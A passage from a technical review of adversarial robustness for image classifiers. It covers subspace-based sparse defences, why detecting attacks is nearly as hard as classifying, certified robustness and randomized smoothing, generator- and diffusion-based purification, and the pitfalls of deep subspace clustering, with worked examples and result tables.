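The theorem's conditions are also hard to meet on small images. The proof relies on an earlier result that requires the combined dictionary to preserve the length of certain sparse coefficient vectors to within 10%. These vectors can include three times as many pixels as the attacker changes. If the attacker changes ten pixels, the requirement already fails on a 784-pixel image, because a patch of 30 equal pixels is too similar to a uniform grey image. This is an original calculation from the stated condition. The experiment allowed the attacker to change 30 pixels.

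SBSC's theory has similar gaps. It also has to restrict the attacker, because, as Bafna and colleagues note, no algorithm can guarantee good recovery if the attacker can make any change within an l-infinity cap. The Fourier method limits the number of changed pixels. Thaker and colleagues instead assume that the perturbation is a combination of attacks in SBSC's dictionary, but an informed attacker has no reason to choose such a perturbation.

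### Why detection is not much easier than classification

Detection seems easier than classification because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is limited. Suppose a classifier can also reject inputs. Call it robust at distance ε for a clean image if it labels that image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of it. Such a detector can be turned into an ordinary classifier that is robust at distance ε/2:

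1. If the detector accepts the input, use its label.
2. If the detector rejects the input, search within ε/2 for an input that it accepts, and use that label.

Suppose the clean image is at 0 on a number line, ε is 4, and an attacker moves the image to 2, where the detector rejects it. The search covers every point within 2 of the attacked image, from 0 to 4. It must find an accepted input because the detector accepts the clean image at 0. Every point in that range is also within 4 of the clean image, so any label the detector gives there is correct. In general, the triangle inequality ensures that two steps of ε/2 never go farther than ε. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

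Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. This can reduce accuracy on clean images, because the detector rejects those near a decision boundary.

The search in step 2 is usually too slow to run on a neural network, so the theorem doesn't give a practical classifier. Tramèr uses it to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. If a detector's results imply a classifier far better than any known one, either the detector is a major breakthrough or the test was too weak. This argument assumes that slow computation at test time can't produce much more robust classifiers. Tramèr knows of no way to do this and argues that the main limit is data, since adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images.

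Twelve of the fourteen detectors he examined implied classifiers well beyond the best then available. Three of them use ideas close to the subspace model. One estimates the local intrinsic dimension around an input, and another uses principal component analysis. The third measures the input's distance from each class in the network's features, adjusted for how much the features vary.

| Detector | Dataset and cap | Accuracy implied by its results | Best known classifier at half the cap |
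|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimension | MNIST, l2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Distance from classes in feature space | CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Principal component analysis | ImageNet, l-infinity, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

The third column counts an image as a success if the detector labels the clean version correctly and either rejects the attacked version or labels it correctly. Where a paper didn't give this figure, Tramèr subtracted the classification error, the false-alarm rate and the rate of missed attacks from 100%. For another detector on CIFAR-10, these were 5%, 20% and 19%, which leaves 56%. The best classifier at half the distance reached 10%. The same detector's test on MNIST allowed l2 perturbations of 8.9, which is about the l2 norm of a typical digit image and more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a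 different digit.

Most of the fourteen papers tested only fixed attacks, which probably explains the gap. Certified results, which are mathematically proven to hold against any attack within the cap, show no such gap. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier had 39% accuracy at a cap of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

This check would probably not expose an overstated claim about SBSC on digits. Detection under its l-infinity cap of 0.3 corresponds to classification under a cap of 0.15, and known classifiers already reach 94% accuracy under a larger cap of 0.25. A claim that an SBSC detector reaches 90% accuracy at 0.3 would therefore look plausible, and only an adaptive attack could show whether it was true.

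## Certifying that a prediction cannot change

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same label everywhere in a specified region around an input, so no attack that stays inside that region can change the prediction. A failed attack does not prove this, because a different attack might succeed.

A certified prediction can still be wrong. If a classifier labels every picture a dog, its prediction is certified for every possible image, but it is wrong about every cat. Pal and Vidal point out in *Certified Defenses Against Near-Subspace Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks* that a certificate guarantees a correct answer under attack only if the classifier was right about the original input. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the prediction is both correct and certified.

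### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what data must be like for any robust classifier to exist. They scale the images to fit in a ball of radius 1 and consider perturbations of Euclidean length up to ε. Suppose that some classifier withstands all such perturbations on all but a fraction δ of inputs. They prove that at least one class then has all but δ of its probability in a set with a volume of at most

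**C × e^(−nε)**

Here n is the number of pixels and C is the volume of the region where the classifier predicts that class. Pal and colleagues call such a class concentrated.

A robustly classified image must be at least ε inside the border of its region, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near the border. Shrinking the radius of a disc from 1 to 0.9 leaves 81% of its area, but the same change to a 784-dimensional ball leaves only about 10⁻³⁶ of its volume. By the Brunn-Minkowski inequality, which bounds the volume of a sum of sets, no other region inside the ball keeps a larger share when its border moves inward by the same distance.

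The theorem is weaker than it looks because most of its bound comes from an assumption. Pal and colleagues assume that clean images lie at least ε from the edge of the ball, and this alone confines them to a fraction (1 − ε)ⁿ of its volume. The theorem adds that the images fill a tiny share of their own class's region. With ten regions of equal volume, that makes the bound ten times smaller, which is little compared with the factor of 10³⁶ from the assumption.

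Concentration doesn't guarantee robustness, because two classes could be concentrated on the same small set. A second theorem therefore also assumes that the classes are separated. If each class has all but δ of its probability in its own set, and at most γ of it within 2ε of the other classes' sets, then some classifier has an error of at most δ + γ under attack. This classifier labels a point as class k if the point is within ε of class k's set and farther than ε from all the others. A clean image that is in its own class's set and more than 2ε from the others keeps its label, since a perturbation of length ε leaves it within ε of its own set and farther than ε from the rest.

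This proof uses only the separation, not the small volume. Pal and colleagues hope to reduce the required distance from 2ε to ε, but that can't work in general. If two classes are single points 1.5ε apart, an attacker can move either point to the midpoint, where any label is wrong for one of the classes.

Earlier impossibility theorems, which seemed to rule out robust classifiers, assume that each class is spread fairly evenly over the space. Their bounds no longer rule anything out when classes are sharply concentrated, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

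Data near a union of subspaces can satisfy both conditions. A layer around a nine-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space is thin in 775 directions. If it fills a tenth of the available width in each, it fills about 10⁻⁷⁷⁵ of the volume. Separation depends on the angles between the subspaces. If two subspaces are 10 degrees apart, like the closest ones in Extended Yale B, any image of length 1 in one subspace is at least 0.17 from the other. If the images lay exactly on their subspaces, a classifier could withstand any perturbation shorter than 0.087.

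Some errors remain when the subspaces intersect, because images near the intersection are easy to confuse. In an example from Pal and colleagues, the classes are thin layers around two perpendicular hyperplanes in a cube with sides of length 2, and the error is guaranteed to be at most about 2ε, or 10% for ε = 0.05.

### Concentration in real images

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured concentration by fitting a box around each class's images, aligned with the images' principal directions. They computed the negative logarithm of the box's volume divided by n. For photographs of vegetable seeds, this rate rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the classes were more concentrated at higher resolution. The exact values depend on how the researchers altered the photographs, because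 they made about 100 versions of each to get enough images.

Attacks nevertheless became easier as image resolution increased. For one undefended network, the mean squared change per pixel at which 90% of attacks succeeded fell tenfold between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues couldn't measure the separation between classes, so they couldn't tell whether the data or the networks caused this.

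Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, generated images that a standard CIFAR-10 network assigned to a given class with more than 90% confidence. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while the real images of a class had an effective dimension of 10 to 20, depending on the measure. Across 18 networks, accuracy under attack was higher when the regions of confident classification had lower dimension. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that ordinary training ignores most of the structure in the data.

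Even when a robust classifier exists, finding it may take too long. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes learning problems in which enough examples would identify a robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm in the broad class of statistical-query algorithms can find it.

### A classifier based on active training points

Pal and colleagues explicitly construct a classifier for data near a union of subspaces. The classifier uses training points from all classes but no attack dictionary.

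1. Put the clean training points in the columns of a matrix S.
2. Write the input as x = Sc + e, where e is the error, and minimise ‖c‖₁ + (λ/2)‖e‖₂². A larger λ demands a closer fit.
3. Solve the dual problem instead. As in the recovery proof, it assigns a price to each pixel. The list of prices d must not give any training point, or its negative, a value above 1.
4. The allowed price lists form a polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces. Completing the square in the dual objective shows that the best d is the point of the polytope nearest to λx.
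5. Find the active training points, whose value under d is exactly 1 or −1.
6. Take a vote over their labels.

The dual solution equals λ times the error e, so a point is active when its correlation with the error reaches the maximum of 1/λ, much like the active blocks in Thaker and colleagues' solver. Every training point with a nonzero coefficient is active.

Theorem 4.1 of the paper states that the active set is the same for every input x′ for which λx′ lies in

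**C(x) = F(x) + V(x)**

F(x) is the face of the polytope that contains d. V(x) consists of all sums of the active points with non-negative weights, with any active point of value −1 negated first. These sums point straight out from the face. After a move from a point on the face in one of these directions, the starting point is still the nearest point of the polytope, so the active points and their vote don't change.

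### A worked example

Let the training points be (1, 0) for class 1 and (0, 1) for class 2, with λ = 2. Both coordinates of the dual vector must lie between −1 and 1, so the polytope is a square. The classifier multiplies the input (1, 0.2) by λ to get (2, 0.4), then finds the nearest point of the square, (1, 0.4). Only the first training point has an inner product of 1 with (1, 0.4), so the classifier predicts class 1.

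| Input | Doubled | Nearest point of the square | Active points | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | (2, 0.4) | (1, 0.4) | (1, 0) | Class 1 |
| (0.5, −0.4) | (1, −0.8) | (1, −0.8) | (1, 0) | Class 1 |
| (50, 0.4) | (100, 0.8) | (1, 0.8) | (1, 0) | Class 1 |
| (1, 0.6) | (2, 1.2) | (1, 1) | Both | Tie |
| (0.3, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) | None | No votes |

The face is the right side of the square without its corners, and V(x) points to the right. The certificate therefore covers the unbounded strip of all inputs whose first coordinate is at least 0.5 and whose second is strictly between −0.5 and 0.5.

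An unbounded region gives less protection than it seems to. Moving in an unbounded direction means adding multiples of the active training points, which makes the input look more like images that already support the predicted class. An attacker who wants a different label will instead head for the nearest border, which is only 0.3 away, at (1, 0.5).

That distance is also hard to compute for real images. The paper's appendix gives a formula, but it treats every border as if it passed through the origin, and in this example it yields −0.2. A corrected formula would still need all the corners of the face, and Pal and colleagues acknowledge that there can be very many.

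The five-pixel ring shows that a wrong prediction can be certified. When e₁ is missing from class A's training set, the training points have length one, and λ = 2, the active points for the input e₁ are b₁ and b₅. Both belong to class B, so the classifier predicts the wrong class, and the certificate for that prediction is unbounded.

### Comparison with randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is a standard way to certify any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies them all and takes the majority label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p, the label can't change within a Euclidean distance of

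**σ × Φ⁻¹(p)**

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to the corresponding number of standard deviations. For p = 0.9, the radius is 1.28σ. The certified region is a ball, so neither it nor the polyhedral region normally contains the other.

Pal and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST, with each image scaled to length 1. With 10,000 training images and λ = 2, their classifier labelled about 97% of the test digits correctly and took 11.7 seconds per image.

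They first looked for perturbations that only their method certifies. They attacked a smoothed network with PGD, projecting the image back into the polyhedral region after each step. The smoothed network's certified accuracy fell below 10%, the level of random guessing, at a perturbation length of about 0.06. Its accuracy under these attacks fell below 10% at about 0.4, while the polyhedral classifier kept its original accuracy.

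The last result was guaranteed, because the attack never left the region where the polyhedral classifier's label is constant. It shows that the regions contain large perturbations that fool a smoothed network, but it does not show that the classifier withstands every perturbation of length 0.4. A few of the attacked digits also looked ambiguous.

The comparison of certified accuracy also puts smoothing at a disadvantage. Pal and colleagues estimated p from 100 noisy copies with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100 are classified the same way, the lower bound on p is only 0.933, which limits the certified radius to 1.5σ. With 100,000 copies, the limit would be 3.8σ.

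They then considered the reverse case, perturbations that smoothing certifies and their method does not. A large enough ball will stick out of the polyhedral region. Since the exact distance to the border is hard to compute, they used HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the predicted labels, to find perturbations that changed their classifier's prediction.

Finally, Pal and colleagues combined the methods by smoothing their own classifier, which gives it a certified ball. In the worked example, noise with σ = 0.2 leaves the input (1, 0.2) inside the strip with probability 92.7%. The smoothed classifier therefore has a certified radius of at least 0.29, close to the true distance of 0.3. The label also stays the same however far the input moves to the right, because this only moves the noisy copies deeper into the strip. Pal and colleagues didn't tune either method, so their curves don't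 show how well either can perform.

### CIFAR-10 and the limits of the method

For CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues repeated the comparison using features from two existing networks instead of pixels. Their classifier again kept its accuracy inside its certified regions at perturbation sizes where the smoothed classifier did no better than guessing. It was more accurate with features designed for subspace clustering, which lie closer to a union of subspaces, than with features designed to match human judgements of similarity.

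These certificates apply to changes in the features. A tiny change in the pixels could cause a large change in the features and take the input out of the region. Pal and colleagues leave open whether this happens, so their experiment doesn't establish robustness to ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 images.

The paper names two main limits. The method assumes that the training data are clean and lie exactly on the subspaces, but real training data may be noisy, and real datasets may have no subspace structure at all. Theorem 4.1 still holds in both cases because its proof works for any set of training points. Accuracy suffers, however, because the active points may belong to the wrong class.

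The theorem doesn't cover SBSC. Under SBSC's block norm, the set of feasible dual vectors generally has curved sides, so the proof's argument, which relies on flat faces, would need to change.

### Later certificates that use the structure of data

In *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) extended the existence theorems to attackers who can change up to k pixels by any amount. They renamed concentration "localization" to avoid confusion with an older mathematical term. The volume bound is now proportional to e^(−k²/n), which is weak when k is small. For ten changed pixels on an MNIST digit, it allows a class that occupies a tenth of the space to have its images spread over 98% of that tenth.

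Box-NN, a new classifier, covers the training data with boxes and gives an input the class of its nearest box. The distance to a box is the smallest number of pixels that must change for the input to enter it, so altering one pixel changes each distance by at most one. If the nearest box is 3 pixels away and the nearest box of another class is 10 away, changing any 3 pixels cannot change the label. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Box-NN improved on the best earlier certificates for attacks of this kind over a wide range of attack sizes.

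Other researchers changed the shape of the region that smoothing certifies. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) projects inputs onto one low-dimensional subspace before smoothing. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, its certified regions had volumes at least ten times larger than those of earlier methods. But the projection removes any change perpendicular to the subspace, so a region can gain much volume without extending farther in the directions that matter most to an attacker.

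Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, shape the noise to match how the 500 training images nearest to the input vary. The certified region becomes an ellipsoid that is longest in the directions of greatest variation. They tested a network that detects smiles in CelebA photographs:

| Noise scale σ | Certified accuracy, ordinary noise | Certified accuracy, shaped noise |
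|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93% | 92% |
| 0.10 | 72% | 92% |
| 0.50 | 45% | 92% |
| 1.00 | 45% | 86% |

At the highest noise level, the classifier with ordinary noise answered "no smile" for every face, so its 45% comes entirely from the unsmiling faces. The two columns also involve very different amounts of noise. In an example from another experiment by Niazi and colleagues, with σ = 1 for both, ordinary noise moved the input by 90.3 and shaped noise by 5.2. They also ran tests with noise of equal size, which suggest that restricting the directions does help.

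The certificates are meant for natural variation. They cover only changes within the span of the neighbours' variation, and a typical attack also has a part outside that span. They also keep the shape of the noise fixed when the input changes. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to a deployed system that finds new neighbours for each attacked input, because that system is a different classifier.

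Some recent work certifies simpler parts of a network. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* derives exact certificates for a linear classifier that follows a fixed projection, and shows that a sparse projection improves them. *CCAR* (2026) trains a network to put the features of each class in a separate subspace. It proves that small perturbations of the features can't cause a misclassification if the clean features lie strictly in the right subspace. As with the CIFAR-10 experiment, a guarantee about pixels would also require a limit on how much a pixel perturbation can change the features.

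Combining smoothing with a detector that rejects suspicious inputs can produce false certificates. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) studies systems that discard some noisy copies and count votes only among the rest. If a system discards 90% of the copies and one label gets 90% of the remaining votes, that label has only 9% of all the copies. Putting 0.9 into the usual formula can give a radius that is too large. In one of the paper's examples, the formula gives a radius of 0.19 although the label changes at a distance of 0.10.

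They prove that the formula remains valid if the retained copies are those in a convex set, which is a set that contains the line segment between any two of its points. The set of inputs close to a union of subspaces is generally not convex, since the segment between points near two different subspaces passes through the gap between them, so a filter that keeps only such inputs needs another certificate. Counting each label's votes as a share of all the copies, including the discarded ones, always gives a valid radius, which is exactly 0.10 in their example.

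## Replacing the linear model when the data are curved

The linear signal model performs poorly on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10. Thaker and colleagues measured SBSC's average accuracy under attack at 23.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 17% on CIFAR-10. Guessing among ten classes gives 10%. The CIFAR-10 test used only 100 images, so the 17% could easily be off by 7 points, but any plausible error would still leave the accuracy low.

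### Why the linear model failed

The failure has three possible causes. The images of a class may lie far from any low-dimensional subspace, the subspaces of different classes may overlap, or new attacks may not resemble combinations of the attacks in the dictionary.

SBSC's accuracy on clean images would help to show whether the attack dictionary is the main problem. If that accuracy is low, the dictionary can't be the main problem. Thaker and colleagues report this accuracy only for MNIST.

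Overlap is as hard to avoid on Fashion-MNIST as on the digits, because the images also have only 784 pixels. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values each, and random subspaces overlap less in this larger space. Two random 200-dimensional subspaces are typically about 60 degrees apart at their closest, compared with 29 degrees in the 784-dimensional space. But real photographs share large smooth areas of colour, so their subspaces are probably much closer than random ones.

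The best evidence comes from Thaker and colleagues, who kept the attack dictionary but replaced the signal dictionary with an image generator. Accuracy rose by 43 points on Fashion-MNIST and by 61 points on CIFAR-10, so the signal dictionary must account for most of the misclassified images.

The new method also classifies differently, passing the reconstructed image to the original neural network, whereas SBSC picks a class by comparing residuals. On attacked digits, the choice between these made almost no difference to SBSC, but the 2023 paper doesn't repeat that comparison on the harder datasets. The generators also presumably learned from the full training sets, which contain thousands of images per class, while each dictionary block contains 200. A larger dictionary might have closed part of the gap without a curved model.

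### A generator in place of the signal dictionary

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a short list of random numbers into an image, and the other network tries to tell generated images from real ones. After training, the generator alone serves as a model of clean images. The equation for an attacked input becomes

**x′ ≈ G(z) + Dₐcₐ**

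where G is the generator and z is its list of input numbers. The attack part is the same as before.

In the five-pixel ring, a dictionary that represents all of class A can also produce every other image. A generator with two inputs, position and brightness, could produce the bright dot without producing arbitrary combinations of dots. But its output has to change continuously, so as the dot moves from one pixel to the next, the generator may produce an image with both pixels half lit, which belongs to class B.

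To find z and cₐ, Thaker and colleagues minimise the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the block norm of cₐ:

1. Find a starting z by searching for the generated image closest to the attacked input, as in an earlier defence called Defense-GAN. For digits, this means ten random starts with 100 steps each, keeping the best.
2. Move z a small step in the direction that reduces the error.
3. Move cₐ in the direction that reduces the error, then shorten each block's coefficient vector by a fixed amount. If the amount is 2, a block of length 5 shrinks to length 3 and a block of length 1 becomes zero.
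4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 500 rounds.
5. Give G(z) to the neural network to get the class. For the attack type, choose the attack block that leaves the smallest error after subtracting G(z).

The method sets λ to 0.35 times the value at which all attack coefficients would be zero. It does not require retraining the classifier, but it runs the generator hundreds of times for every input.

### What the convergence theorems assume

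With a generator, the problem is no longer convex, and a search can end at a wrong solution. Suppose images have two pixels and G(z) = (cos z, sin z), so clean images lie on a circle, and the only attack atom is (1, 0). The input (1, 0.6) could be the clean image (0.8, 0.6) plus 0.2 times the atom, or (−0.8, 0.6) plus 1.8 times the atom. Both explanations have zero error, and a search that starts close enough to the second will end there. A penalty on the atom's coefficient favours the first.

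Thaker and colleagues handle this difficulty with an assumption called a local error bound. Let f be the squared error and let (z\*, cₐ\*) be a pair that reproduces the input exactly. The bound requires a positive number μ such that, at every point the algorithm visits,

**(length of the gradient of f)² ≥ μ² × (distance to (z\*, cₐ\*))²**

Under this assumption, the gradient can therefore be zero only at the chosen solution, which rules out most of the ways a nonconvex search could fail. If the search reached the second explanation in the circle example, the gradient would be zero but the distance to the first explanation would not, so the bound would fail.

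Their Theorem 3 covers the problem without a penalty (λ = 0) and also assumes that the generator's activation functions are smooth. With a suitable step size η, every round multiplies the squared distance to the solution by at most

**1 − 4η²μ²(3/4 − ηρ/2) + 4ηε**

Here ρ is the largest curvature of the error and −ε is its most negative curvature. The factor can be below 1 only if μ is more than about 1.9 times √(ρε), so that the gradient outweighs the negative curvature. With ρ = 1, μ = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and η = 1, the factor is 0.79, so less than 1% of the squared distance remains after 20 rounds. Shrinking by a constant factor each round is called linear convergence.

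Theorem 5 is a similar result for the version with a penalty. Under a related inequality for the objective value, each round multiplies the gap between the objective and its lowest value by at most 1 − μ/(2ρ). The theorem gives no direct guarantee about the coefficients. Thaker and colleagues also point out that with a penalty, the minimiser is not necessarily the pair that produced the input.

Earlier theory on finding a generator's input required the generator's weights to behave like random ones. Thaker and colleagues show that this requirement implies their error bound outside small problem regions, and they tested the bound on some generators with non-random weights. In one example, the weights came from a matrix of ones and minus ones with perpendicular rows. All 50 runs reached the right solution, with an average μ of 1.07.

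These were one-layer generators with known solutions. They used leaky ReLU activations, which have a corner at zero and so don't meet the smoothness assumption of Theorem 3. For the real generators, the bound remains a conjecture. One could test it on images the generator produced, since their true z is known.

### More attack atoms than pixels

The attack dictionary has 6,000 columns but only 784 rows for clothing and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Thousands of independent combinations of its atoms therefore add up to zero, and adding any of them to cₐ leaves the reconstruction unchanged. If the atoms also span the whole image space, they can reproduce the difference between the input and any generated image, including one of the wrong class.

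Without a penalty, zero error is then no evidence that the algorithm found the right attack. Suppose an image has two pixels, the clean signal is known, and three attack types have one atom each: P = (1, 0), Q = (0, 1) and R = (0.6, 0.8). The true attack is R with a coefficient of 1. Gradient descent from zero instead finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean length, with coefficients of 0.3 for P, 0.4 for Q and 0.5 for R. This solution reproduces the attack exactly, but with all three types active.

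Theorem 3 doesn't contradict this, because its assumption fails. If the true coefficients contain a part that cancels out in the reconstruction, gradient descent from zero can never recover that part. The error bound can at best hold around some other exact solution. The derivation of ρ and ε for a one-layer generator, in an appendix to the paper, has a related problem. It assumes that the attack dictionary's smallest singular value is above zero and takes this to guarantee that the error curves upward in every coefficient direction, but a dictionary with more columns than rows always has directions in which the error is flat.

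The block norm makes the right answer likely. In the example, it is 1 for R alone and 1.4 for P and Q together. But the convergence theorems don't compare right blocks with wrong ones, as the 2022 recovery conditions do for linear signals. A complete guarantee would have to show that no generated image plus wrong attack blocks explains the input with a lower norm. The 2023 paper doesn't prove this, so the support for its attack labels comes from experiments.

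### Results with the generator

The table compares the linear model with the generator on all three datasets. The attacks target the original neural network, whose accuracy is in the second column.

| Dataset and attack | Network | Class: linear | Class: generator | Attack type: linear | Attack type: generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity | 0.03% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 73.2% | 92.3% |
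| MNIST, l2 | 44.1% | 85.3% | 89.6% | 46% | 63% |
| MNIST, l1 | 42.0% | 86.0% | 87.8% | 36.6% | 95.8% |
| **MNIST, average** | 28.7% | 82.8% | 84.2% | 51.9% | 83.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, l-infinity | 2% | 16% | 63% | 30% | 42% |
| Fashion-MNIST, l2 | 10% | 20% | 68% | 55% | 59% |
| Fashion-MNIST, l1 | 12% | 35% | 68% | 15% | 48% |
| **Fashion-MNIST, average** | 8% | 23.7% | 66.3% | 33.3% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 0% | 15% | 76% | 14% | 48% |
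| CIFAR-10, l2 | 0% | 18% | 87% | 36% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, l1 | 0% | 18% | 71% | 63% | 44% |
| **CIFAR-10, average** | 0% | 17% | 78% | 37.7% | 56% |

On digits, the generator hardly improved classification but made the attack type much easier to identify. Accuracy in identifying l1 attacks rose from 36.6% to 95.8% with the same kind of attack dictionary, probably because the generator left less of the clean digit to be mistaken for an attack.

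The linear detector did better in one case, l1 attacks on CIFAR-10, with 63% against 44%. This mainly reflects how often it output "l1", because its average over the three norms was only 37.7% on CIFAR-10 and 33.3% on Fashion-MNIST, and a detector that ignores the image would average 33.3%.

On the two harder datasets, the method is still much less accurate at identifying the type of attack than at classification. For CIFAR-10, Thaker and colleagues attribute this to the target network, a large WideResNet, which doesn't meet the attack dictionary's assumptions. The method identified l2 attacks most reliably there, even though the printed l2 cap of 0.05 limits them to a thirtieth of the Euclidean length that the l-infinity cap permits. The l2 cap may be a misprint for 0.5, because 0.05 is also the size of a single attack step.

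Rebuilding clean images with the generator can also lower the network's accuracy. On clean digits, accuracy falls from 99% to 94%. On CIFAR-10, the network's clean accuracy is 96%, but Thaker and colleagues don't report how much rebuilding alone lowers it. Lin and colleagues rebuilt clean CIFAR-10 test images with an older and simpler generator. A classifier recognised only 44% of the rebuilt images when they searched directly for the closest image, and 59% when they used a trained network to choose z, although the latter images were farther from the originals in pixels. The 2023 method used a much stronger generator, StyleGAN-XL, which takes the class as an additional input. Its search usually ended at an image of the right class even when it started from a wrong class.

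As with SBSC, none of these attacks was tailored to the defence, and tailored attacks have badly weakened other defences based on generators.

### Diffusion models as the signal model

Diffusion models have replaced GANs in much of image generation. A diffusion model trains a network to remove Gaussian noise that has been added to images in increasing amounts. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it gradually. Nie and colleagues applied this to attacked images in a 2022 paper that Thaker and colleagues cite among purification methods. Their method adds enough noise to an attacked image to mask the perturbation, then removes both together. This produces a cleaned image but doesn't identify the attack, though one could subtract the cleaned image from the input and compare the difference with an attack dictionary.

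If the data lie in a single subspace and follow a standard Gaussian distribution within it, the best possible denoiser projects the noisy image onto the subspace and divides the result by 1 + σ², where σ is the noise level. A perturbation in a random direction would keep only about 11% of its length after projection from 784 dimensions onto nine. A perturbation within the subspace shrinks only as much as the image does. Purification therefore works best against perturbations that look unlike clean images, but an informed attacker can look for ones that resemble them.

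With several subspaces, the denoiser also has to decide which one the image came from. Wu and Cai (2026), in *Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions*, write the direction in which the denoiser moves an image x as a weighted sum over subspaces. The weight of a subspace is the probability that x came from it. Each subspace contributes a pull straight back towards it, equal to

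**−(x − projection of x) / t**

where t is the variance of the noise, and a second part that moves x within the subspace.

The weights work like a soft version of the residual rule. If an image is 0.1 from one subspace and 0.7 from another, and the two are otherwise equally likely, the nearer subspace gets a weight of 56% at t = 1, 92% at t = 0.1 and almost 100% at t = 0.01. Heavy noise hides the attack but also leaves the class uncertain.

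*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) connects unions of subspaces to the way diffusion models learn. It studies a simplified denoiser that picks one subspace and projects onto it. The paper proves that when there is only one subspace, minimising the usual training loss is equivalent to principal component analysis. When there are several, it is equivalent to subspace clustering, which assigns each training image to the subspace that captures the most of its length and chooses the subspaces to maximise the total squared length captured.

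They conclude that the number of training images needed grows in proportion to the dimension of the subspaces. If a class has fewer images than its subspace has dimensions, even knowing the correct assignments isn't enough to determine the subspace. The guarantee of success in a July 2026 revision requires far more images, at least on the order of K⁶ × d log K for each of K subspaces of dimension d. For ten nine-dimensional classes, that is about 21 million per class, ignoring constants. This bound is probably very pessimistic, since simulations with up to three subspaces went from failure to success within a range of 2 to 15 training samples.

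The theory also assumes that the subspaces are perpendicular and have equal dimensions. To see how well such a model describes real images, Wang and colleagues estimated each component's mean and main directions from data. They then generated images from this model and from a standard diffusion network, starting from the same noise, and measured the average distance between the results. They also compared the model with a single Gaussian distribution.

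| Dataset (lower is closer) | Single Gaussian | Several low-dimensional Gaussians | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 72.62 | 57.56 | 21% |
| MNIST | 69.12 | 62.53 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33.55 | 31.29 | 7% |
| FFHQ (faces) | 36.75 | 35.78 | 3% |

On the two photographic datasets, the flat pieces reproduced the overall structure of the images but lost fine detail. Each component also has its own mean, so unlike the blocks of a dictionary, it needn't pass through the origin. This freedom may partly explain why the model appears to do well on Fashion-MNIST, where SBSC failed.

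Wu and Cai don't assume that the subspaces are perpendicular or that the data within each one follow a Gaussian distribution. They prove that the number of samples needed to learn the data to within an error of ε grows roughly as ε⁻ᵏ, where k is the largest subspace dimension and is at least 2. The number of pixels doesn't affect this rate, but halving the error for a nine-dimensional class takes 512 times as many images. In Wang and colleagues' result, the number of samples grows much more slowly with dimension because there is little left to learn about a Gaussian distribution once its subspace is known. Wu and Cai's proof uses an estimator that first finds the subspaces from data, which they describe as a theoretical device rather than a practical alternative to neural networks.

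Both papers cite the work of Brown and colleagues to support modelling images this way, but that work tested for separate manifolds, which may be curved. Neither paper proves anything about attacked inputs.

### Learning features that form subspaces

Another approach keeps the linear model but applies it to features, which are lists of numbers that a network computes from an image's pixels. The network is trained to place the features of each class in their own subspace.

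An early version, *Deep Subspace Clustering Networks* (2017), needs no labels. It trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks that convert an image to features and back. A layer between the two networks rebuilds each image's features as a linear combination of the other images' features. If the features form a union of subspaces, each image should need only others from its own subspace, so the coefficients show which images belong together.

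*A Critique of Self-Expressive Deep Subspace Clustering* (Haeffele, You and Vidal, 2020) showed that the training objective often doesn't encourage this geometry. The simplest problem is scale. If all the features are halved and the second network doubles them, the reconstructed images stay the same but the penalty on the features falls. Repeating this pushes the penalty towards zero without changing how the features are arranged.

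Fixing the total size of the features leads to a different collapse. With an l1 penalty on the coefficients and exact reconstruction, the best solution maps all but two images to the origin and gives those two the same features up to sign. Each of the two reconstructs the other with a coefficient of 1 or -1, so the total penalty is 2 however many images there are. If 100 images all had features of length one, each would need coefficients with an l1 norm of at least 1, for a total of at least 100. Minimizing the penalty therefore favors the collapsed solution, which is useless for clustering. Two other common penalties put all the features on a single line.

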